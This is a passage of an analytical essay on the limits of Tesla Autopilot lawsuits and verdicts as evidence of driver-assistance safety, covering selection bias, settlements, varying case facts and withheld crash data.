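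Only failures reach court, because nobody sues when a driver catches Autopilot's mistake or when Autopilot steers around a hazard the driver hadn't seen. Suppose two driver-assistance systems have each led to ten lawsuits, one after a million trips and the other after a hundred million. The lawsuits might look equally bad, though a trip with the first system would be a hundred times as likely to lead to one. Case records therefore can't show how often people and machines fail together, or whether a pair is safer than a person driving alone.

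Most failures don't reach a verdict. Fortune reported in 2025 that suits over Tesla crashes often ended in dismissal or settlement. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla turned down an offer to settle the Benavides case for $60 million. If it had accepted, there would have been no verdict dividing responsibility 67–33. *Tesla Settles Potentially Costly Lawsuit Over Autopilot Death* (Carscoops, 2026) reports that the company settled another case in September 2026. The cases that go to trial may be unusual, for example because the victims were bystanders or the two sides disagreed widely about their chances of winning.

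The cases that do go to trial can involve quite different facts. In 2023, before the Florida verdict, a jury cleared Tesla in a case over a death. Fortune (2023) reports that the company argued that the driver had been drinking and that there was no evidence he had switched Autopilot on. The two verdicts don't show that juries have become harsher on manufacturers.

Trial evidence can also be incomplete because the manufacturer often holds the data. In October 2025, according to Electrek, Bloom sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Less determined plaintiffs might have gone to trial without that data, and the jury would have had the driver's confession but much less information about what the car had detected.
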